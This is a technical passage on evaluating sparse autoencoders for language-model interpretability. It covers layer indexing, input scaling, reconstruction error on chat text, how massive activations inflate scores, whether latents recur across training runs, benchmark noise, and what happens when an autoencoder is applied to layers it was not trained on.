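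Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states that starts with the token embeddings, so the stream after layer 12 is entry 13. In most current models the last entry has also gone through the final normalization, so it isn't the raw stream. Neighbouring layers have similar streams, so an error of one layer may raise the FVU only a little. Running the SAE on the supposed layer and the ones just before and after it can identify the right layer, which should have the lowest FVU.

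The last setting is the scale of the input. Gemma Scope 2 SAEs take raw activations. With OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the user first has to subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates and divide by the vector's length, as Delisle and Tan describe in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). If the input to a JumpReLU SAE is much too small, hardly any latents reach their thresholds and the reconstruction is little more than the constant b_dec, while far too many latents fire if the input is much too large. A wrong scale is harder to notice with a TopK SAE because, when its biases are small, halving the input also halves the reconstruction and barely changes the FVU relative to that input.

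One test checks the model, hook point, layer and scaling together. Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual Gemma Scope latents, shows texts that activate each latent and how strongly they activate it. Running one of those texts locally should give nearly the same values. If the values differ by a constant factor, the scaling is wrong. If they look unrelated, the model, hook point or layer is wrong.

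### L0 on ordinary text

It is best to measure L0 on plain web text first, since the published values usually come from similar text. Delisle and Tan ran 24 Gemma Scope SAEs on Wikipedia articles, which gives an idea of how close a match to expect. For 20 of them, L0 was within 11% of the value in the SAE's label. For the other four, all at layer 9 of the 9B model, L0 was 13% to 18% above the label.

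Their six Llama Scope SAEs had an L0 of 29 to 35, below the suite's published value of about 50. The gap may come from the text they used, or from a difference in input scaling, since they used the released weights directly. A gap this large is worth explaining before trusting the SAE's other outputs.

L0 may move further on conversations even when nothing is wrong, but a several-fold jump, like the one Kissane and colleagues saw with Gemma v1, suggests a problem.

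### Error on your own conversations

McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2 mainly on pretraining text, so their scores don't show how well it works on conversations. A user can measure that in an afternoon by taking a few hundred prompts like the ones in the planned project, applying the chat template, and letting the model write the replies. They can then label each token as part of the template, a user turn or a model turn, and compute the FVU for each group. The first token of the sequence belongs in its own group, because it can dominate the FVU of any group that includes it.

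The choice of mean in the FVU matters for template tokens. The same marker has a similar activation in every conversation, so an SAE can score well against the overall mean by reproducing only what stays the same. Measuring against each marker's own mean shows whether the SAE also captures what differs between conversations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Both versions are worth computing.

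For delta loss, splice in the reconstruction at one group's positions at a time, and measure the loss only on the reply. If the model sampled its reply at temperature 1, from its full next-token distribution p, the expected delta loss has a simple form. With q as the distribution after splicing, it is

average over tokens drawn from p of [log p(token) − log q(token)] = KL(p ‖ q).

This can't be negative, so an SAE can't improve its average score here by undoing some of the chat training, as the base SAE for Qwen 1.5 seemed to do on web text.

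The pattern of scores helps to locate the fault:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups are bad, and so is web text | A loading mistake |
| Web text is fine, template tokens are bad | The SAE's training text had few or no turn markers |
| User turns are fine, model turns are much worse | A base SAE on a chat model, or training text unlike the model's replies |
| FVU is excellent, delta loss is bad | Massive activations are hiding the error, or the SAE drops a small but important direction |
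| FVU is far above 1 | A few outlier tokens that the SAE's training excluded |

For an SAE trained on web text, an FVU about 5 percentage points higher on conversations is normal, going by Galichin and colleagues' tests.

### How massive activations inflate the score

Early MLP layers write extremely large values into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Attention heads then use those tokens as attention sinks, attending to them by default when little else in the text is relevant. The values are so large that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, can account for almost all of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

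The model depends on PC1. Replacing its value with the average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. But PC1 carries little information about the text. Linear classifiers on four text-classification tasks averaged 86.2% accuracy on the full activation, 86.3% with PC1 removed, and 38.7% on PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 the content, and they use a separate score, content FVU, to measure how well an SAE reconstructs it.

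To see how the two scores are related, split the error x − x̂ on each token into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. If w is PC1's share of the variance, dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_content.

Training on squared error pushes an SAE to get PC1 almost exactly right, since most of the possible error is there. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

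FVU_content ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w).

For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, this approximation is accurate to within 0.2%.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so 1 − w is 0.00112. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance, which would normally be very good. But dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives a content FVU of 0.33, so the SAE fails to explain a third of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still explain 99.89% of the total variance.

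| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE is 180 times better than the Gemma-2-9B SAE by total FVU, but about 50% worse by content FVU. Comparing total FVU across models, or across layers of one model, is therefore close to meaningless when PC1's share of the variance differs.

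These SAEs are small, four times as wide as the stream, and the test texts were at most 128 tokens long. Short texts exaggerate the problem because first tokens make up more of the sample. With a released SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share fell from 88% on 128-token texts to 33% on 2,049-token ones. w is therefore best measured on conversations of the length the user plans to study.

### The released suites

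The inflation is mostly smaller in the released SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on the 1B model. However, the ratio varies somewhat with depth. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, a middle layer, it is 1.56, and a 16k SAE there has a total FVU of 0.25 and a content FVU of 0.39.

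The Gemma and Llama figures all exclude start tokens. Gemma 3 1B's ratio of 2.1 implies that PC1 holds about half of the remaining variance, so masking the start token doesn't fully solve the problem in that model.

Qwen-Scope has the most extreme ratio, with a median of 98.8 on unfiltered text. The Qwen team had filtered extreme activations out of the training data, so Delisle and Tan also tested the SAEs without such activations, guessing at the cut-off. The table shows results for SAEs with 50 active latents on Qwen3-8B's base model, with a cut-off of ten times the median norm.

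| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 20.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The filter removes about 0.8% of tokens, roughly one per 128-token text. On the rest, the SAEs do a reasonable job. Total FVU can be misleading when the outliers are included. At layer 18, including them improves it from 0.33 to 0.23, although outside PC1 the SAE does about 20 times worse than guessing the mean. The simple division is also less accurate in such cases because the SAE no longer reconstructs PC1 accurately, so computing content FVU directly is safer.

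### Is it enough to drop the first token?

In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cuts the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, because other tokens have massive activations too.

The Llama result also depends on including the start-of-sequence token. When Delisle and Tan left it out, PC1 still held 91% of the variance at positions after the first. A common mistake with chat models is to apply the template as text and then tokenize it with the wrong setting, which drops the start token or adds a second one. Either error could put outliers at positions where the SAE's training data had none.

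None of these tests used chat-formatted text. Some of the outliers that Kissane and colleagues found in Mistral's chat model were at newlines, which chat templates often contain. Listing the tokens with the largest activation norms in a few hundred conversations shows which positions to exclude.

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call a bypass, is to subtract the activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass reduced content FVU from 0.33 to 0.22 and delta loss from 0.115 to 0.065. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions that partly overlap with PC1. In the other models, the bypass cut content FVU by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

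Bypassing PC1 requires retraining, because an existing SAE has learned to encode activations that include it. Anyone using a downloaded SAE can still report content FVU and leave PC1-aligned latents out of any ranking.

### Would another training run find the same latents?

A downloaded SAE is the result of one training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42%. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other run. Across nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a larger number of active latents, and it increased with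 longer training.

These were mostly SAEs on MLP outputs, so the exact percentages may not apply to the residual stream. Some of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, even though its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10.

Delisle and Tan found that the 50 latents that mattered most to the model were less likely to recur across runs than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected for 50 random latents.

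PC1 is responsible for this as well. Suppose the massive activation is a vector of length a along v. One latent with direction v could reconstruct it, but so could two latents with directions

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u,

each firing with strength a, where u is any direction perpendicular to v. The two u parts cancel. TopK training has no reason to prefer one solution over the other, and each run can pick a different u. If a researcher now removes d₂, the reconstruction keeps an error of 0.87a along u, almost as large as the massive activation itself. The loss shoots up, and d₂ looks extremely important. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents perpendicular to PC1. In four models this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

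The fix for an existing SAE is to skip every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity with PC1 of 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents, and the top 50 of the remaining latents recur 77.5% to 96% of the time. Their effects are also much smaller. In GPT-2, the average rise in loss falls from 0.097 to 0.013.

Some SAEs don't need the fix. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred without it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 95% to 100% in every model, because the penalty is lower for one latent along v than for two that partly cancel.

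### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random initialization. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

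Unstable latents fire less often and tend to track surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the description alone with 88% accuracy. A latent described as firing on a word fragment or a punctuation mark is therefore less likely to recur.

Removing a random set of stable latents also worsened reconstruction and next-token loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is consistent with the top-50 result on the same model, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two experiments sample different latents. Latents that jointly rebuild PC1 make up about 1% of the dictionary, so a random sample contains few of them, while ranking by damage puts them first.

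Together, unstable latents span a similar region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differ, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional subspace. The SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. When a concept is spread over such a region, there may be no single latent that represents it.

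### What this means for a claim about one latent

Some claims about a latent don't depend on whether it recurs across training runs. If adding a latent's direction makes the model apologize, the direction has that effect however it was found. The stronger claim that the model has a separate feature for apologies needs evidence from more than one run. It is even harder to conclude from one SAE that the model has no feature for deception, because another run on the same data might produce a latent for it.

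Users of Gemma Scope 2 can check whether a latent recurs across random seeds. At the four depths with the widest choice of SAEs, McDougall and colleagues also released versions trained with different seeds, for one combination of width and L0. A latent recurs in another seed if that SAE has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. A latent that recurs in all the seeds is a much better subject for a paper than one that doesn't.

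Comparing an SAE with others in its suite is a weaker test, because they may share an initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope was initialized with the same random seed. The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 were initialized from the trained base-model SAEs, so a latent that appears in both was not discovered independently.

### Benchmarks beyond reconstruction

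*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, is the standard collection of other tests. Sparse probing uses k-sparse probes to predict properties of texts, such as language or sentiment. Automated interpretability has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description where the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. These tests add information beyond sparsity and reconstruction, because a better trade-off between those two didn't reliably improve the scores.

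They are also noisier than many users assume. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the tests on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. From the spread he calculated how far apart two SAEs have to be before a single run of each can separate them:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
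| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests remove latents and measure whether a classifier loses only the concept it should. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean an untrained SAE is better. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test, but it did not reliably separate variants of one architecture. The tests he audited all use base models, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE will work well on conversations.

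### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a good score comes from training. They first made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

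They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of the network held at or near random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It nearly matched ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
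| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damning than it sounds, because a direction can stay "near random" and still align with a feature. For example, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point r and 0.6 with a perpendicular feature f. That is a strong match in 2,304 dimensions, where random directions have similarities of around 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. With a completely frozen decoder, variance explained fell to 0.58 and RAVEL to between 0.57 and 0.62.

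Sparse probing is the exception, because at one sparsity level the SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Anyone who reports that one latent out of 262,144 picks out refusals should therefore run the same search on an SAE with a frozen decoder or encoder, and use different conversations to choose the latent and to score it.

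Recurrence is a harder test for a poor SAE to pass. Two soft-frozen latents from different seeds that both lean toward f would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36, well short of 0.7. In a related control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. But recurrence can't catch mistakes that every run makes. If L0 is too low or one latent absorbs another, the same wrong latent may well appear each time.

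## What happens on layers the autoencoder was not trained on

Off-layer use means applying an SAE, unchanged, to a layer other than the one it was trained on. For example, Goodfire's SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B covers only layer 19, but a researcher might run it on layer 16 if a refusal direction works best there. The code will run because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer.

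The published measurements, which come from small base models, suggest that SAEs work poorly on layers they were not trained on. In one measurement, moving an SAE by a single layer did far more damage than moving it from a base model to a chat model usually does. The damage is probably smaller in larger models, because each layer changes the residual stream less, but this needs to be measured before anyone relies on it.

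### Every SAE on every layer

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, tested off-layer use directly. They trained one JumpReLU SAE for each layer of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer base model, on a billion tokens of the Pile. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, eight times the 768 dimensions of the stream. They then spliced every SAE into every layer and scored each of the 144 combinations by the share of the loss it recovered:

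score = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_model).

L_model is the model's ordinary next-token loss, L_SAE is the loss after splicing, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means that splicing did not raise the loss, and 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than zeros.

The SAEs worked to some extent on adjacent layers, and better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. Those for layers 5 and 6 were nearly interchangeable. Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that transfer is partial and may be "not completely reliable for downstream applications".

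Even that may be too favorable, because zeros are such a poor baseline. If the gap between L_zero and L_model were as large as in Mistral's chat model, a score of 0.9 would still mean a delta loss of 0.87, which leaves the correct token with less than half its original probability.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) report the stricter metrics in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on three Pythia models and tested each SAE on the other layers too. Each cell of the table shows the FVU followed by the delta loss for the smallest model, Pythia-70m. The table leaves out the last of the six layers, whose activations mostly represent the model's next-token prediction.

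| Training layer | On layer 0 | On layer 1 | On layer 2 | On layer 3 | On layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 1.30 | 0.63 / 4.47 | 0.66 / 4.28 | 0.68 / 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.30 / 0.87 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 2.31 | 0.58 / 3.16 | 0.65 / 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.65 / 1.51 | 0.43 / 0.88 | 0.10 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 1.87 | 0.61 / 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.71 / 2.56 | 0.58 / 1.72 | 0.34 / 1.37 | 0.09 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 1.66 |
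| 4 | 0.87 / 3.71 | 0.78 / 2.83 | 0.57 / 2.99 | 0.40 / 1.65 | 0.14 / 0.37 |

The SAEs have an average FVU of 0.10 on their own layers, 0.37 one layer earlier, 0.44 one layer later, and about 0.60 two layers away in either direction. By comparison, Galichin and colleagues found that switching from a base model to its chat version added only 2 to 3 percentage points. Average delta loss rises from 0.37 on the SAEs' own layers to 1.19 one layer earlier and 1.79 one layer later. A delta loss of 1.79 reduces the correct token's probability to about a sixth of its original value.

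The advantage on earlier layers doesn't hold at every distance. Layer 4's SAE has an FVU of 0.87 on layer 0, while layer 0's SAE has an FVU of 0.68 on layer 4. Delta loss is almost the same in both cases.

### How far this applies to larger models

Pythia-70m has six layers, so one layer is about the same share of it as ten layers are of Gemma 3 27B. Lawson and colleagues also found that activations at adjacent layers become more similar as Pythia models get larger. Reconstruction should therefore worsen less per layer in a large chat model, though it may not worsen smoothly. In Pythia-410m, they saw a sharp change in FVU between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5.

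There seems to be no published matrix of this kind for a chat model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares SAEs trained on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, with ordinary SAEs, but the ordinary ones read only layer 11. Producing the matrix wouldn't require any training, since Gemma Scope 2 already has SAEs for every layer of five chat models.

The indirect evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) reconstructed the activation at one layer of Gemma 2 2B with that layer's own SAE, then gave the model the reconstruction as the next layer's activation, skipping the computation in between. In a second version, they first translated the active latents into the next layer's dictionary. With this translation, skipping a layer from layer 10 of 26 onward raised next-token loss only slightly.

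This shows that consecutive activations in the later part of the model are close enough to substitute for each other. But each SAE in the experiment was still applied to its own layer, so the result doesn't show that one layer's SAE works on the next layer's activations. It might not, because a small change in the activation can push many latents across their thresholds.

### Activations grow, but thresholds stay fixed

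Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the resulting activation vector tends to get longer. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that average activation length increases across the layers of Pythia models. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs increases with activation length. An SAE trained on an early layer therefore has thresholds that are too low for a later layer.

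The invented SAE with five latents and zero biases illustrates the effect. At its own layer, the activation is (1.3, 1.5, 0.6). Suppose the activation at another layer points in exactly the same direction but is 1.5 or 0.7 times as long.

| Latent | Threshold | Dot product, own layer | 1.5 times as long | 0.7 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.95, fires | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 2.25, fires | 1.05 |
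| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60, fires | 0.90, fires | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.98, fires | 2.97, fires | 1.39, fires |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.21 |

At the SAE's own layer, the squared error is 0.5% of the activation's squared length. It rises to 91% for the longer activation, because latents 1 and 2 now fire and add content that latent 4 already supplies, and to 9% for the shorter one, because latent 3 no longer fires. The content is the same in all three activations. Dividing the longer activation by 1.5 before encoding it, and multiplying the reconstruction by 1.5 afterwards, would bring the error back to 0.5%.

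Normalization during training doesn't prevent this, because a downloaded Gemma Scope 2 SAE still expects raw activations on the scale of its own layer.

### The mean moves too

An SAE's constant vector, b_dec, tends to capture what the activations at its training layer have in common. The average activation at another layer is different. This difference is the same on every token, but b_dec doesn't include it, so the SAE uses latents to approximate it, as though it were part of the text's content.

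On a layer the autoencoder was not trained on, a small group of latents fires on nearly every token. In a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, five such latents would leave only 27 to describe the text. In a JumpReLU SAE, they increase L0 instead. Their labels can be misleading because they describe texts that activated the latents at the training layer.

### Directions change even though layers only add

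The direction that represents a concept can rotate between layers, even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. Suppose a model represents apologies with the direction d, and the next layer adds 0.5u whenever d is present, where u is perpendicular to d and both have length one. The combined direction is then d + 0.5u, about 27° from d. An SAE trained on the later layer would probably learn one latent for the combination. The earlier layer's SAE, applied to the later layer, still detects d at full strength but misses 0.5u, which is 20% of the combined vector's squared length.

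In this example, the latent for apologies still works as a detector even though the reconstruction is worse. A latent is therefore worth testing separately before giving up on it, although a high FVU is a reason to be suspicious of the other latents listed as active. Conversely, a latent can turn off without any fault in the SAE, because a later layer can subtract d once the model has used it.

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measure how far two layers' activations have turned away from each other with the angular distance

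distance = arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π,

averaged over tokens. It is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. They report that off-layer reconstruction gets worse as this distance grows.

Leaving out the last layer, the largest angular distance between two layers is 0.45 in Pythia-160M, 0.48 in Pythia-410M and 0.46 in Pythia-1B, all nearly perpendicular (0.5). Even the closest pair in Pythia-160M, layers 0 and 1, is about 0.19 apart, according to the paper's tables of layer groups. When Ghilardi and colleagues trained single SAEs on groups of layers, quality fell faster once the largest distance within a group averaged more than about 0.2, an angle of 36°. Those SAEs were trained on every layer in their group, so an SAE trained on only one layer may need a smaller distance to work well on another.

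### What the dictionary has never seen

Some of the information a layer adds to the residual stream is new. For example, an SAE trained on a layer before the model represents a request as harmful can't learn a latent for that harmfulness. If a researcher runs this SAE on a later layer, it has to approximate the new information with latents for other things or leave it out.

An SAE probably works better on layers before its training layer than on layers after it partly because a later layer's stream still contains much of the earlier layer's content. The later SAE will therefore have latents for that content, while an earlier SAE can't have latents for features that the model hasn't computed yet. Growth in activation size could produce a similar asymmetry, as in the invented example, where overshooting was much worse than undershooting. But Lawson and colleagues still found the asymmetry when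 they standardized their activation vectors to zero mean and unit variance before encoding them. An SAE trained many layers later may, however, lack latents for early details that the model no longer needs, such as the exact spelling of the current token.

Because of the standardization, growth in size can't explain the large errors in the Pythia-70m table. The main causes must be changed directions, missing features and perhaps the shift in the mean. Rescaling an off-layer SAE's input is still worthwhile, but can't be expected to eliminate the error.

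Lawson and colleagues also tried to undo the change in directions with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that converts a layer's activation into the form the model uses at its final layer. They applied the map before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder, in both training and testing. For Pythia-70m, this generally made results worse on layers the SAE was not trained on. For example, when the SAE trained on layer 4 was applied to layer 0, the delta loss rose from 3.71 to 8.73.

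A tuned lens, though, is trained to preserve next-token predictions, so it won't necessarily align the directions an SAE uses. A linear map fitted to predict one layer's activations from another's might do better. *ReSAE* (2026) found that a substantial part of the activations in Pythia-1.4B is linearly predictable across layers, but its method trains new SAEs on the remainder, so it doesn't test whether such a map would make an existing SAE work on another layer.

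### TopK hides the problem, JumpReLU exaggerates it

A TopK SAE picks nearly the same latents whatever the activation's norm, and its L0 is fixed, so L0 can't be used to detect a wrong layer or a wrongly scaled input. A list of 50 labeled latents can look equally plausible at layer 16 and layer 19.

A JumpReLU SAE is more fragile but easier to diagnose. Its L0 will usually rise on later layers and fall on earlier ones. Ordinary ReLU SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs and Llama Scope's converted SAEs should behave much the same way.

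Unfamiliar content can also raise L0. Suresh and colleagues added typos to their test texts and found that unrelated latents began to fire at layer 6 of GPT-2. Text unlike the training data generally activated more latents and often had a higher reconstruction error. Activations from the wrong layer are unfamiliar in a different way, but they seem likely to have the same effect. If L0 stays high after rescaling, the cause is more likely to be the activations' unfamiliar directions than their size.

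### Do latents persist from layer to layer?

Matching studies compare two SAEs trained on different layers and look for latents that seem to represent the same thing. They find more continuity between layers than the transfer matrix would suggest.

Balagansky and colleagues paired every latent in one layer's SAE with exactly one latent in another layer's SAE, choosing the pairs that gave the smallest total squared difference between the weights. Before matching, they folded each latent's threshold θ into its weights by dividing its encoder row and bias by θ and multiplying its decoder direction by θ. The threshold becomes 1 and the SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder directions come to reflect the typical size of activations at their layer, which improved the matches.

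GPT-4o mini checked the pairs of latents by comparing their descriptions on Neuronpedia. When the starting layer was 10, 12 or 20 of Gemma 2 2B, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. In the first ten layers, hardly any pairs had the same meaning.

The paper attributes the poor early matches mainly to the SAEs it used. L0 was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and choosing SAEs with more similar values made the matched latents better at predicting the next layer's activation. It therefore makes sense to keep L0 as constant as the suite allows when comparing latents between layers. Forcing every latent into a pair can't have helped either, since a new feature has no true partner in the layer before.

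In one of their side experiments, at layers 19 and 20, matching latents by decoder directions alone worked about as well as using all the weights, but matching by encoder rows alone worked poorly. The decoder determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder determines when it fires. A concept may therefore keep much the same direction from one layer to the next while the best way to detect it changes, perhaps because different features interfere with it. An SAE applied to another layer still uses its original encoder, so its latents may not fire on the right tokens even if their decoder directions match well.

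*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares only decoder directions and allows several latents to share a match. For a latent in the stream after a layer, the method finds the most similar direction in three other SAEs: one for the stream before that layer, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the feature probably passed through unchanged. If only the attention or MLP output has a close match, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both the earlier stream and either output suggest that the layer modified an existing feature.

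They then checked which of the matched latents fired together on real text. In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of features were hardest to identify in layers 0 to 5, and the pattern was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. The share of features coming from the MLP peaked around layer 18 and then fell, while more features came only from the previous layer's stream. An SAE from around layer 20 is therefore more likely to work on neighbouring layers than one from layer 3.

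Laptev and colleagues also tested some matches causally. When a latent and its best match in an earlier SAE were both active, they removed the match from the residual stream and recorded whether the later latent turned off. This happened much more often than when they removed a latent chosen at random from the five most similar. They found it difficult to match distant layers directly, so they linked neighbouring layers in a chain. Balcells and colleagues (2024) match latents by how closely their activations correlate, which Laptev and colleagues note takes a lot of data.

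### One concept, but not always the same latent

The results from multi-layer SAEs seem to contradict this continuity. A multi-layer SAE uses one dictionary for the whole stream and treats each layer's activation as a separate training example. In the ones that Lawson and colleagues trained, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could change from token to token. They had expected latents to turn on at some layer and stay on at later ones.

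To measure how widely a latent's activations spread over layers, the researchers treated its activations at the different layers as weights and computed the variance of the layer number. The average variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's variance over all tokens. The models included Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Latents spread over more layers in larger models, at least when the researchers combined many tokens.

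One possible explanation is that the SAE learned several copies of the same latent, each for a different layer. Copies should have similar decoder directions, but the researchers found few pairs with a high cosine similarity. Another is that these SAEs keep only the top 32 latents. A latent that falls from 30th to 35th place counts as inactive even if its dot product has barely changed, so the results probably understate how many layers the underlying directions persist across.

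The two kinds of study also use different criteria. Matching looks for the most similar latent in a new dictionary, and two latents can share a description such as "legal terms" while firing on different tokens. Off-layer use is much stricter because it requires the same latent to fire on the same tokens. If a latent doesn't fire at another layer, the SAE may be failing there or the model may not be using that direction at that point, and the lack of firing alone doesn't show which.

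### Measuring the fall-off on your own model

Suppose a researcher wants to use Goodfire's layer 19 SAE at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure below requires little more than forward passes and works for any SAE on any layer.

1. Collect a few hundred conversations in the chat template, with replies written by the model. Use half for estimating means and sizes and the other half for scoring. Exclude any token that has a massive activation at one of the layers under test, so that every layer uses the same tokens. Storing 100,000 tokens from all 32 layers would take about 26 GB at 16 bits, so it is easier to process a few conversations at a time and keep running totals.

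2. For layers 14 to 24, compute the mean activation m and the typical distance from it, s, which is the square root of the average of ‖x − m‖². Compute the angular distance from layer 19 as well, after subtracting each layer's mean. Without that step, a large mean shared by both layers can make them look more alike than they are. If the distance at layer 16 is well above 0.2, the SAE will probably do badly there.

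3. Run the SAE unchanged on each layer, including layer 19. Record L0, FVU and the delta loss from splicing at that layer, measured on reply tokens. Also compute Delisle and Tan's content FVU, which excludes the first principal component, and recompute that component for each layer. If layer 19 doesn't have the lowest FVU, check for a loading mistake before going further.

4. Repeat the test with a rescaled control. For an SAE from layer j and an activation x from layer i, encode

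 x′ = m_j + (s_j ÷ s_i)(x − m_i)

 instead of x. If x̂′ is the SAE's output, convert it back with

 x̂ = m_i + (s_i ÷ s_j)(x̂′ − m_j)

 before computing the error or splicing. This corrects the size and the mean but leaves directions as they were.

5. Compare the two runs. If rescaling brings FVU and delta loss close to their values at layer 19, size and mean were the problem, and the rescaled version is the one to use. If it brings L0 back to normal but FVU stays high, the directions have changed or the dictionary lacks features. With a TopK SAE, expect less difference between the runs, and judge the result by FVU and delta loss.

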